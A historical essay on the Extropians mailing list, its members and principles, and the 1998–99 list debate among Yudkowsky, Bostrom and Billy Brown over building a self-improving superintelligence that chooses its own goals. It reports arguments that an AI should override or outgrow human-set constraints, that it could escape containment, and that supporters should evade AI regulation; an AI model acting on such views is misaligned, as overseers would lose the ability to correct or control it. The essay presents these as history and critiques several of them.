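# The Extropians mailing list and the early debate about superintelligence

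## The Extropians mailing list and the ideas its members shared

The Extropians mailing list was an email forum, started in 1991 or 1992, where programmers, philosophers, economists and other futurists argued about technologies that nobody had yet built. They discussed machines more intelligent than any person, computer copies of human minds, devices that assemble goods atom by atom, and cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Members called themselves Extropians, after extropy, a philosophy of the British-born writer Max More that favours unlimited improvement of human life through technology and reason.

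The list matters to the history of AI risk because its members asked what goals a superhuman machine would have, and whether anyone could choose them, when hardly any university researchers worked on the question. Some members later made careers of it. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More counts among the participants Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. More has a motive to exaggerate the list's legacy (the same comment credits Extropians with creating Bitcoin), but Yudkowsky's participation, at least, is easy to confirm because his posts survive under his own name.

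### How the list worked

An email list has one address for the whole group, and a program forwards whatever a subscriber sends there to everyone else. The Extropians used a program called Majordomo. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, told newcomers to join by sending it a message containing only the words "subscribe extropians" and their own address. Messages then arrived in the order people sent them, at any length, with no votes or rankings to move the better ones to the top.

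Subscribers replied to a message by copying lines from it, putting a mark in front of them, and writing a response beneath each. In a post of 3 August 1996, More replied this way to a subscriber, Tim Freeman, who had guessed at the reasons for an old privacy rule. More agreed with the first guess, doubted the second and rejected a third. The format suited people who liked precise argument, since a weak step in a long message would get its own reply. It also let the person replying choose which lines to keep, and a broad disagreement could split into many small ones.

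Exchanges moved quickly. On 16 June 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) complained that nobody had kept the list's early messages. Later that day More (1999), who had practically all of them, told him to relax. Members could not recall a message after sending it, so a member who changed his mind had to say so in a new message, while the old one stayed in everyone else's mailbox.

Traffic varied widely. Statistics that James Wilson forwarded to another mailing list (*Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, 1994) show 24 messages from 21 people on the Extropians list between 23 May and 3 June 1994. Wilson joked about how quiet things had become, so this was probably a low point. The archive of the later, public years holds roughly 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people, far more than most subscribers could have read, and the same arguments recurred as new people arrived.

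### Founders and dates

The list grew out of the magazine *Extropy*. More, then a graduate student in philosophy at the University of Southern California, published the first issue in August or September 1988 with Tom W. Bell, another graduate student, who also wrote as T. O. Morrow. They printed fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (2000), a sceptical portrait by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew one leading member well and had corresponded with others. More still signed his articles Max T. O'Connor at the time. He took the new surname to remind himself always to improve, according to James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism*. By the time More moved the magazine to the Web in 1997, it had published seventeen printed issues and, by Goertzel's account, had several thousand subscribers.

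The founding date of the Extropy Institute, the non-profit body that More and Bell set up around the magazine, is less certain. The Institute itself claimed 1988 in its *Transhumanist FAQ*. *The Subculture*, a book chapter on the movement, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report* both give 1990, and the chapter adds the futurist FM-2030 as a third founder. The magazine's contents suggest a later date. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the articles, lists a notice by More in issue 9 titled "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches". Issue 8 dates from the winter of 1991–92, according to a citation in a list exchange of September 1998, and the Internet Archive dates issue 10 to 1993, so More's notice came out in about 1992. The year 1988 is most likely when the magazine was founded. An informal start in 1990 and a public launch two years later would explain the other dates, though none of these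 sources describes such a gap. On the founders, More's own comment at Roots of Progress mentions only "two graduate students (me being one of them) with no money".

The Institute ran the list, but neither More nor Bell created it. In the August 1996 post, More credited Perry Metzger, a computer-security specialist, who "originally started this list, though very soon turned it over". More gave the year as 1991 in his 1997 information sheet, but as "1991 or 1992" two years later. In early August 1996 he told a subscriber that no archive existed for the list's "first five years", which implies 1991. Goertzel and the Lifeboat Foundation also give 1991, but they may have followed the Institute. The earlier year seems more likely, and if it is right, people were arguing on the list before the Institute had announced itself.

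The list was private for its first five years. Harvey Newstrom, who belonged to it, recalled that only paying members could join and that they were not allowed to copy posts to outsiders. The evidence for the fee is his recollection, which survives because Yudkowsky quoted it in his complaint. Max More wrote that the list was private but did not mention a fee. One reason he gave for the privacy was that people could speak their minds without their employers hearing about it. In the summer of 1996 the Institute dropped the rule against copying and opened a public archive on the Web.

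The Institute also built up other activities around the list. Goertzel dates its first conference to 1994, while the Lifeboat Foundation gives 1992. Goertzel's date fits much better with More's description of the June 1995 meeting, where the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the keynote, as the second conference. In *Extropy Institute needs you!*, More (1999) reported that almost 1,000 people had a free electronic membership, but that the Institute had fewer paying members than three years before. He attributed the decline to the Institute making most of its forums as easy to use for outsiders as for members.

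In about 2003 the Institute reorganised the list under the name extropy-chat, with six moderators and membership open to anyone. The Institute's FAQ describes the renamed list as newly formed, and the latest references in the FAQ are from 2003. Three years later the Institute's board closed the organisation and declared its mission "essentially completed", but the list continued.

### The extropian principles

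More and Bell wrote a first joint declaration for issue 5 of the magazine. From issue 6 on, More published *The Extropian Principles* in his own name and revised it repeatedly. An older version, preserved on the web page *Extropians*, has five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The 1998 version of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) has seven. It calls optimism "practical" instead of dynamic and replaces boundless expansion with "perpetual progress". Two new principles, open society and self-direction, cover much of what spontaneous order had covered.

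In 1998, More defined extropy as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". The Extropy Institute later insisted that the word was a metaphor and that nobody could measure extropy. Extropians were one kind of transhumanist. Transhumanists think that humanity should use science to go beyond its present form, and they call someone who has overcome humans' evolved biological and psychological limits a posthuman. The Institute expected posthumans to have a greater potential for good or bad than humans have, just as humans have more than other primates.

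Four of the principles bear on the debate about superintelligence. Boundless expansion, or perpetual progress, sets no upper limit to intelligence and treats humans as a transitional stage between animals and posthumans. Anyone who accepted it had no grounds to object to superhuman minds as such. The question remained which minds those would be and what would happen to the people already alive.

More used "self-transformation" to mean that people should improve themselves with drugs, computers and connections between the nervous system and machines, and should not try to remake others except by example and persuasion. He expected people to "co-evolve with the products of our minds" and finally to merge with their technology. In this view, superhuman intelligence is something that people become, and a machine that overtakes them from outside does not fit easily.

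Practical optimism was the principle hardest to reconcile with warnings about AI. More asked Extropians to dismiss "gloom, defeatism, and negativism", and a person who predicted that AI would end in disaster could easily sound like a defeatist. But he also separated optimism from faith, which he defined as confidence that some external force, whether God, the State or extraterrestrials, will solve our problems. Waiting passively for a benevolent superintelligence to put everything right would have counted as faith too. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but a few lines later he wanted Extropians to be "surging ahead".

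The strongest shared idea was distrust of central authority. Max More argued that no group of experts can understand, let alone control, a society made up of people like themselves, and that many experiments at once will beat a single plan. He accepted strict or hierarchical communities as long as members could leave. The Institute's FAQ rules out socialist, fascist and theocratic Extropians but allows a minimal state, public funding of basic science, and "polycentric law", under which competing bodies make law as firms make goods. Goertzel thought the range of views was much narrower in practice and called the vast majority of Extropians radical libertarians. Although this was an acquaintance's impression rather than a count, any proposal to put one very powerful AI in charge of everyone's safety was going to meet resistance on such a list.

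The principles contain no forecasts. More wrote that they deliberately specify no "particular beliefs, technologies, or conclusions". Two people could therefore accept all of them and still disagree about whether thinking machines were ten or a hundred years away and whether to fear them.

### Ideas that members brought with them

Members drew on a small set of shared readings for their forecasts. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, answered newcomers' questions about what nanotechnology and the Singularity were and when each would arrive. Four writers supplied most of the material.

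The oldest of the ideas comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. List members usually wrote of a superintelligence, an SI or a Power, meaning a mind far better than the best humans in nearly every field.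 They called the first step a seed AI, which Goertzel explains as a fairly simple program of moderate intelligence that can make itself smarter and smarter by modifying its own code. They called the climb from human to superhuman level a hard takeoff if it took hours to months, and a soft takeoff if it took years or decades.

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, contributed the idea of nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he claimed that engineers would learn to build machines out of individual molecules, and that these machines could assemble almost any stable object atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He cited living cells as proof, since they already run on molecular machinery. Some bacteria copy themselves in fifteen minutes, according to the Institute's FAQ. In the later and more technical *Nanosystems* he examined ways such machines might fail, including heat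 vibration and quantum uncertainty, and argued that none was a real barrier. According to the Institute's summary, the technology would lead to computers millions of times denser and faster than those of the day, robots small enough to enter a cell and repair its DNA, and desktop factories that could reproduce themselves in hours. Its anonymous writer estimated that all this could come in as little as ten years if trends held, but personally guessed twenty or twenty-five.

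Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the best-known description of uploading, which means copying a brain's working structure into a computer so that the mind runs there. In *Mind Children* (1988) he imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who stays awake throughout. The surgeon scans the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and when he notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and the patient's thoughts are running on a machine. Moravec held that the person survives, because a person is a pattern and not the particular matter that carries it. He expected supercomputers to match the brain's processing power by about 2010, and cheap personal computers to do so by about 2030. According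 to Reboil, the second issue of *Extropy* reviewed the book, and issue 11 carried an article on uploading by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle.

The list took its most contested word, "singularity", from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. In a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he claimed that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes: single computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that existing models would fail after that point, for much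 the same reason that an animal cannot foresee what humans will do. He doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine locked up for long, and he counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. For that reason, and because he thought it would be easier, he urged more work on intelligence amplification (IA), which raises human intelligence with drugs, implants or software instead of building a separate AI.

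People soon used the word "singularity" more loosely than it had been defined. The Institute's FAQ credits Vinge with a broader version, in which nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading together speed up development until "nothing beyond that time can reliably be conceived", and acknowledges that some transhumanists did not find the notion useful at all. Vinge himself debated the idea on the list in September 1998. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) includes two of his posts, along with posts by the programmer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson and others.

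## Who took part and where they went next

People invited to the September 1998 discussion with Vinge can easily be mistaken for members of the mailing list, but an invitation shows only that Hanson thought them worth asking. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* names the 34 people he asked for written comments. They include Hanson himself, I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian, alongside regular posters such as Finney and Yudkowsky. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge answered them. Then, from 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list.

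### Four ways of belonging

Popular accounts of the Extropians tend to treat four groups as one: regular posters, subscribers who only read, writers for *Extropy* magazine, and outsiders who joined for a single discussion. Some people belonged to several of these groups. Hanson posted, wrote for the magazine and organised the debate with Vinge. Vinge was an active guest who wrote two of the fifteen posts in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*.

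Subscribers who never posted are the hardest to trace because they left nothing in the archive, but the list could still influence people who only read it. According to More's comment at Roots of Progress, the novelist Charles Stross said that years of reading the list had given him the ideas for *Accelerando*. The story is second-hand, and More does not mention whether Stross ever posted.

McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, reported that the Extropy Institute had about 360 paid-up members and "another 500 checking the mailing list". If those numbers are right, the list had more non-paying readers than the Institute had paying members. This is hard to reconcile with Harvey Newstrom's recollection that only paying members could join the list in its private years. Perhaps the rule had lapsed by 1995 or was never strictly enforced.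 McClellan presumably got the figures from Max More, who admitted to him in the same conversation that the Institute was "just scraping by", so there is little reason to suspect that More inflated the number of paying members.

Members also ranked one another informally. In February 1999, during an argument about how to improve the list, Yudkowsky assigned some of the responsibility to three "Real Extropians". He left himself out because he had not "been around long enough", although he had subscribed for more than two years. The Extropy Institute, however, defined an extropian by values and attitudes, which a person could hold without subscribing to anything.

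For the history of the superintelligence debate, the useful test is whether a person's posts survive under their own name, a narrower test than any of these. A magazine article or conference talk shows a connection to the movement, but not that its author ever replied to anyone on the list.

### Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler and others at the edge

Minsky and Drexler often come first in lists of prominent members. Goertzel named both, along with Kevin Kelly of *Wired* and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, as well-known figures "behind the movement", a looser but more accurate description.

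Minsky gave the keynote at the Institute's 1995 conference, and Hanson invited him to comment on Vinge. But he has no byline in Reboil's index of the magazine (a few entries credit only "Various"), and none of the fifteen selected posts from 1998 is his. Other people brought his views to the list. In September 2001, for example, J. R. Molloy pasted in part of an interview about Minsky's next book, *The Emotion Machine*, after another subscriber had thanked Molloy for an earlier Minsky piece.

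In February 2001, members were passing round a rumour that Yudkowsky had got into a fight with Minsky. Yudkowsky wanted this corrected to "Minsky snapped at Yudkowsky at a Foresight event". Minsky was an adviser to the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation for promoting nanotechnology. Drexler introduced him as the speaker in Minsky (1995), *Virtual Molecular Reality*, a talk on computing with molecular machines. Drexler and Minsky therefore moved in a circle that overlapped with the list, which probably explains why later writers said they were on it. The members who gossiped about Minsky wrote as if he were not there to read it.

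Drexler has a better claim than Minsky to have taken part in the list. He contributed to a forum on "nanarchy", meaning automated police and defence systems, in issue 12 of *Extropy*, together with Hanson, Finney and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, and to a set of forecasts in issue 15. If the magazine drew that forum from an exchange on the list, which the line-up makes possible, he posted at least once during the private years. Those years are missing from the public archive, but More had kept copies, so an early post by either man could still turn up. Until one does, Drexler counts as a contributor to the magazine and Minsky as a speaker and an invited guest. Drexler took up AI risk much later, as a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. There, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, he developed an approach called Comprehensive AI Services, which treats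 advanced AI as a collection of specialised services instead of a single agent with its own goals.

Peter Voss, who later founded the AI company a2i2, wrote "Extropy Now!" for issue 17 of the magazine, so his connection to the movement is documented. The evidence for Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, is less direct. *The Future Is Extropian*, a summary of an essay by a former insider who writes as Axios, reports that Axios ran the list in 1996 and worked at a2i2 with Voss and Legg from 2001 to 2003. This does not connect Legg to the list itself, and the summary raises the possibility that the essay claims too much credit for the Extropians.

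### The people who carried the debate

On 28 November 1996, Yudkowsky, then seventeen, wrote to a man who had spoken highly of nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune*, telling him that "human history ends in less than thirty years" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*). Several subscribers had discussed introducing the man to the group, but nobody else had written to him. Yudkowsky had taught himself outside school and university and had no research post. On the list he first urged people to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and later worked on how to give it friendly goals. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He started the discussion site LessWrong in 2009. By 2025, when he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, he was arguing that nobody should build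 superintelligence with anything like present methods.

Nick Bostrom, a Swede, was a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics when Hanson invited him to comment on Vinge. He repeatedly asked what a superintelligence would want and whether a single power would end up in charge of the world. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and he published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Oxford closed the institute in 2024. Anders Sandberg, another Swede from the list, worked with him at the institute. Sandberg had trained in computational neuroscience in Stockholm and was mainly interested in the brain and how one might copy it. In 2008 he and Bostrom wrote a long technical report on what whole brain emulation, the academic name for uploading, would require.

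Robin Hanson came to the list from artificial intelligence research, which he had done at Lockheed and NASA before taking a doctorate in social science. McClellan called him chief among the magazine's thinkers. He wrote there about using betting markets to find out which claims are true, and about what would happen to wages if people could copy uploaded minds. He usually asked what economics implied about a forecast before he accepted it. He later taught economics at George Mason University, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of uploads.

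Max More contributed the philosophy, and distrusted forecasts in which one machine suddenly changes everything. He was born in Bristol and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. McClellan reports that as a student he became the first person in Europe to sign up to be frozen by Alcor, an American cryonics company. He later ran Alcor for about a decade. He also formulated the Proactionary Principle in opposition to the precautionary principle, which demands that people hold back a technology until they know it is safe.

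Some of the list's programmers became better known for their work on digital money than for their views on AI. Hal Finney worked on PGP, a program for encrypting email, and wrote two of the selected posts of 1998, including one on whether humans could understand posthumans. About ten years later he received the first Bitcoin payment, sent by the currency's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. He died in 2014. Nick Szabo published an article on "smart contracts", agreements that software carries out automatically, in issue 16 of *Extropy*. He was interested in law and institutions and was not closely involved in the disputes about AI.

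Wei Dai was a more central figure. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* places him on a mailing list for cryptographers for two years, then on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, and on LessWrong from 2009. His home page, *Wei Dai*, lists b-money, a scheme for untraceable digital payment, alongside headings on the social costs of intelligence and on AI safety. Journalists have proposed each of the three as Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, but none of the proposals has been proved. Max More's claim that Finney and other Extropians created Bitcoin goes beyond the evidence.

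Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer and critic, was unusual on the list for turning its arguments into popular books. *The Spike* (1997) was one of the first books about the Singularity for general readers. Mitchell Porter, also Australian, and the American Damien Sullivan were both on Hanson's guest list and have posts in the 1998 selection. Sullivan has two posts there, the same number as Vinge. Porter still writes about AI on LessWrong. Eugene Leitl, also on the guest list, wrote from Munich and argued mostly from hardware and biology.

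Billy Brown wrote about how fast a machine could improve itself, and den Otter, who signed with only a surname, wanted people to upload themselves before anyone built an AI. As far as is known, neither went on to a public career in AI safety. They matter here because Yudkowsky and others had to answer them, and some of the clearest statements of a position on the list come from replies to people like these, who had no reputation.

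### How many people wrote

Two small samples give an idea of how far a few people dominated the list. In the quiet fortnight of 1994 for which Wilson forwarded the statistics, no one sent more than two messages, but Max More's address accounted for 18 per cent of the text. *extropians by date* (1999) indexes a hundred consecutive messages from a busy period in autumn 1999. Twenty-nine names appear on it, and seven of them sent 66 of the messages. Someone using the name Spudboy100 sent fifteen, and Robert Bradbury, who wrote on subjects from carbon dating to AI, sent thirteen.

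Very few of the hundred messages concerned superintelligence. Almost forty have the word "religion" in the subject line, most of them in a quarrel about whether members should bash it. One thread, "Preventing AI Breakout", was about containing a dangerous machine and has nine messages by seven people: Bradbury, Yudkowsky, Finney, Broderick, John Clark, Matt Gingell and Joseph Sterlynne. Another, on AI motivations, has four messages by three people, including Bradbury. In all, nine people discussed the subject that later made the list famous. Hanson, Bostrom, Dai, Szabo and Max More do not appear in the sample, which may cover only two or three days at the traffic of those years. It is much too small to rank anyone, but it suggests that the debate depended on whoever happened to be posting that week, with a few regulars such as Yudkowsky.

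The archive for August 2000 suggests that AI was a minor topic on the list. *Extropians By Subject* lists 1,633 messages from that month. Three of the subject lines name AI, and three concern whether soya is safe to eat. This count misses some discussions of AI that had other headings, such as "How to build a Mind", but patents, gun laws, genetically modified crops and food supplements took up far more room. Most people now know the list only through its AI threads, which were selected because of later interest in the subject.

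### The make-up of the membership

No proper survey of the members is available, so their make-up has to be inferred from names, addresses and visitors' impressions. The names suggest that the debate was overwhelmingly male. Gayle Pergamit, who co-wrote a book on nanotechnology with Drexler, is the only woman on Hanson's guest list of 34. Men wrote all fifteen selected posts. Of the 29 names in the hundred messages from 1999, two clearly belong to women, Natasha Vita-More and the astronomer Amara Graps, who sent four messages between them. Several people used screen names, so the true number of women may be somewhat higher.

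Few women wrote on the list, but the offline movement was a little more mixed. At the 1995 meeting in Los Angeles, McClellan met Vita-More, an artist then called Nancie Clark, and Regina Pancake, who made props for science-fiction films and had come to Extropianism through cryonics after a car crash. He also interviewed Romana Machado, who worked at Apple on the Newton handheld computer. Machado told him that list members called her Mistress Romana because of her "rather dominant attitude in argument".

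McClellan found the movement "mainly made up of Americans", but prominent Swedes and Australians, and the Englishman who led the Institute, strongly influenced the superintelligence debate. All of them wrote in English, and all the main participants wrote from rich countries.

McClellan described the members as programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and scientists. The addresses in the 1994 statistics are consistent with this. Four of the thirteen personal addresses in the two rankings belong to American universities. Fewer members had built AI systems for a living. Hanson had, and Alexander Chislenko, who posted as Sasha, gave Goertzel's AI company, Intelligenesis, as his workplace in his signature to *More on message filtering*. Most of the others had thought hard about machine intelligence but had never tried to build it. Minsky, the only member of the circle who had spent his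 career on it, did not take part in these discussions.

The list's politics were as narrow as Goertzel claimed, at least on the surface. In 1999 Yudkowsky signed his messages with "Voting for Libertarians". Subject lines from August 2000 include "Government at war with citizens" and "Somalia prospering", written when Somalia had been without a central government for nine years. Max More told McClellan that private owners would look after the oceans and the air better than governments would, and that the benefits of new technology would reach the poor in time. Members with other politics also wrote in, and one thread that August was about whether Extropians differed more on values or on facts.

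## The case for building superintelligence soon and letting it find the right goals

From about 1996 to early 2000, Yudkowsky argued that nobody, himself included, knew what was objectively right, but that a sufficiently intelligent mind could find out. He saw this as a reason to build a superintelligence, and said programmers should design it to look for the answer instead of putting their own guesses into it.

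In a post of 7 December, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled once predicting that the Powers would be ethical. He had been content with this prediction until he admitted to himself that he did not know what "ethical" meant. By the time of the post, he accepted that the right goal might be one that no human would like.

### From no goals to one goal

The argument starts from distrust of human wishes. On 2 December, Yudkowsky (1998) told another subscriber, Paul Hughes, that human goals are left over from hunter-gatherer tribes and serve evolution. He said that someone who puts his own survival first is "embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He wanted a highest goal that did not take any such wish for granted. Hughes (1998) replied that the brain producing this "pure logic" had evolved too, and that if both the logic and the wish to survive were suspect, he would choose to stay alive.

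Alejandro Dubrovsky then asked to see the chain of logic, and on 3 December Yudkowsky (1998) wrote it out. Imagine a mind with no goals at all. Either every possible goal has zero value, or at least one has some other value. Call the probability that at least one goal matters p. If nothing matters, all choices are equally good, so that possibility adds nothing to any of them:

Expected value of a choice = p × (its value if something matters) + (1 − p) × 0

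The probability p that something matters multiplies the value of every option equally, so it cannot change their order. Suppose p is one in a hundred, and one action would be worth 10 and another 4 if something mattered. Their expected values are 0.10 and 0.04, so the first is still better. The mind can therefore act as if something matters without having proved it.

This produces a goal whose content is unknown. To argue from that goal to building superintelligence, Yudkowsky added two claims that he thought very probable but too complex to justify in an email. The first is that a superintelligence is the best means of discovering what has value. The second is that it will try to give its goals the correct values and act on them. "I don't see anything else for a superintelligence to do," he wrote. If both claims are true, creating a superintelligence is worthwhile whatever the right goal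 turns out to be.

The argument is attractive because it treats moral ignorance the way scientists treat ignorance of physics. In January 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that there is no difference in kind between asking for the mass of a particle and asking what to do now. On that view, permanently building today's moral opinions into a powerful machine is the same mistake as building in a flat Earth would have been five hundred years ago.

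*Coding a Transhuman AI*, which Yudkowsky announced on the list on 7 September 1998, turned this reasoning into a design for a program. Under its "Interim Goal System", the AI works towards the unknown goal until it discovers what that goal is. Its "Prime Directive", which Ross Finlayson copied into a post in November 1999, forbids programmers to put "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into the AI. That ruled out anything like the laws against harming people in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Yudkowsky counted a goal as forbidden if the AI could not have thought of it unaided, by logic alone.

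Damien Broderick objected that no mortal can know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky conceded that the rule might not be achievable and suggested a plainer one: check the reasoning three times, make sure the AI knows that it can be wrong, and otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind". Finlayson thought the directive was sound but worried that an AI competing with people for materials might conclude, truthfully and logically, that it was better off without them.

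### Bostrom's objection

Yudkowsky thought people needed two assumptions to debate morality rationally, which he together called "Externalism". His "logical assumption", LA1, is that moral questions have real answers that are the same for every observer and don't depend on anyone's opinion. His "rational assumption", RA1, is "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you."

On 4 December Bostrom replied that RA1 is false. People may not know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, but that does not mean they know nothing. Probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and together they could write down many more such truths. So some of what people already know bears on when and how to build a superintelligence. If postponing the singularity by one year would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it,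 Bostrom was "pretty sure" that the right thing would be to wait.

Yudkowsky answered three hours later. He agreed that if RA1 is wrong, "it takes my argument with it", and that a radio message from the stars containing the meaning of life would have the same effect. But he denied knowing that torture is wrong. He would say only that it is, with at least 90 per cent probability, not right, and that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He added that perhaps he should have worded RA1 to distinguish absolute from probable knowledge. Two days later Yudkowsky (1998) thought that he and Bostrom were "basically in agreement".

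Bostrom had already pointed out, correctly, that his own argument works equally well with probabilities. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that torture is wrong has moral information and can use it. Yudkowsky could ignore the case for waiting a year only if he were so ignorant that no outcome looked better to him than any other, and he did not claim to be that ignorant.

Yudkowsky's better reply was that if protecting the living really is right, superintelligences will see this and act on it, so people can leave the moral obligations to them. This argument no longer depends on RA1, but Yudkowsky knew that it depends entirely on superintelligences doing what is right. If they were not bound by morality, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", and he saw no way of finding out whether they were "short of trying it".

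### Why it had to be soon

Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he did not care morally when the singularity came, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so. He would have accepted a delay for better odds, but he was in a hurry because he thought the odds got worse every year.

He had given Hughes his reasons on 2 December. As technology advances, it takes fewer resources to create a superintelligence and fewer to destroy the world, until one person with nanotechnology could do either. A small group might seize the technology first and keep everyone else from using it, but it would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat. Slowing progress would not remove any of these dangers and would only give the weapons that already existed more time to go off.

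Bostrom accepted "sooner is better" as a rule of thumb but thought some cases clearly justified a delay to take more precautions. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 6 December that delay always does harm and circumstances affect only how much, because it cannot be better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake. This argument holds only if the smarter party wants what is good for the rest of us, or at least what is good, which was the point in dispute.

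The next year, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He did not think these dates the most likely, but thought that more destructive technologies would probably arrive first if it took longer. Volunteers would develop the core design as open source, companies would use it as a programming aid and build an industry around it, and a non-profit institute would pay for the final stage. The AI would then improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose AI regulation and to evade it if it passed. He thought it would be safest if hardly anyone outside technophile circles heard of the singularity, but doubted that this was possible. After founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he marked much of the plan as obsolete, mainly because he now expected a small private team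 to need fewer resources.

### The truck and the guarantee

Yudkowsky thought the builders would fail if they tried to make the machine protect people, which even supporters of building it quickly might ask them to do. In the post of 6 December he compared the singularity to a "titanic, three-billion-ton truck" heading for humanity, which nobody could stop or divert, though people might get run over trying to slow it down.

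To support this image, he argued that a self-improving mind will revise its goals as it learns, and that any mistakes in the original goals will either cancel out, leading the mind to the correct answers, or grow, leading it somewhere nobody can predict. Programmers can therefore help the mind find the truth, but they cannot choose a different destination and expect it to get there. He gave a 1 per cent chance that built-in constraints could bring people to a paradise when the outcome would otherwise be extermination.

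The truck metaphor overstates his case. A day later he wrote that the singularity "surely isn't inevitable", because one nuclear war could delay it by hundreds of years, and that trying to coerce it "will put us in hell". If programmers can make things go that badly, they have some influence on the outcome. His argument supports the narrower claim that they could ruin the outcome much more easily than they could choose it. Bostrom (1998) replied on 7 December that people should try to get into the driver's seat early, before the truck picked up speed.

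Bostrom had also remarked that, moral or not, people would want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to them. Yudkowsky replied that doing so would be "every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death", and more certainly evil. This followed from his premises. If human survival is good, a superintelligence that does what is right will preserve people without being told to. A guarantee would make a difference only if the superintelligence had found that something else was better, and it would then force the superintelligence to do wrong. Yudkowsky took that possibility seriously, and on 4 December he gave a 98 per cent probability that the singularity was a good thing but only 40 per cent that human awareness was, in both cases assuming that anything has meaning at all.

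The reasoning leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence could know what is right and still do something else. Bostrom called a guarantee of survival a "wise moral insurance policy" for that case, because a selfish machine might destroy human lives that turned out to have great moral value.

Yudkowsky was willing to accept a superintelligence's decision against humanity, but not to make that decision himself. He told Hughes that he had never proposed to exterminate anyone, and that such decisions should be left to superintelligences if at all possible. In March 1999 he explained that he would not use humanity for spare atoms under any conditions, because a fallible mind could wrongly believe that the conditions had been met. He planned similar precautions for the AI. For instance, it should ask a human to review any change to its goals, and it should keep such rules for as long as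 it could. Once it became superintelligent, the reasons for the rules would no longer hold and the rules would lapse, so they would protect people only from mistakes the AI made before then.

### Billy Brown's argument from software

Billy Brown reached a similar recommendation without relying on moral truth. On 9 December Brown (1998) asked the others to "trust the programmers on programming questions". He argued that nobody knew how to build a superhuman AI. People could at best make something that might evolve into one, and any constraint on it would have to evolve in step with the rest. He pointed out that programmers cannot write even simple, unchanging software without bugs, and a seed AI would consist of at least several hundred thousand lines of code that rewrites itself. A fixed moral module would eventually break, or the AI would find a way round it, while a module that could change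 would mutate unpredictably. Brown concluded that the best anyone could do was teach the AI to work out its own rules and hope that these required it to be nice to fellow sentient beings.

He also thought that giving an AI a particular morality amounted to mind control, and that the more intelligent the AI became, the more likely it was to notice. If the morality its programmers gave it condemned mind control, it would have grounds to turn against them.

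The point about bugs is serious, but it also applies to Brown's alternative. If self-modification corrupts a rule against harming people, it can equally corrupt the habit of working out good rules. Yudkowsky (1999) tried to show why the two cases differ in *Comparative AI disasters*, a thought experiment of 26 February about two nearly identical AIs. One has the built-in goal of maximising joy, with no reasons attached. The other has the Interim Goal System and a reason for everything it pursues. Both know that they are fallible and should not harm humans. They make the same choices until each redesigns the part of itself that handles goals. The AI with reasons can then rebuild its goals from them, while the other may decide that its unexplained goal is left over from bad design and drop it.

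This gives a good engineering reason to spread a goal through everything an AI knows and to explain the goal to it, but it does not show that a goal must be objectively true to last. An AI that wanted to maximise joy would also have a motive to preserve that goal, since losing it would probably mean less joy. Nobody could test either guess, because neither AI existed.

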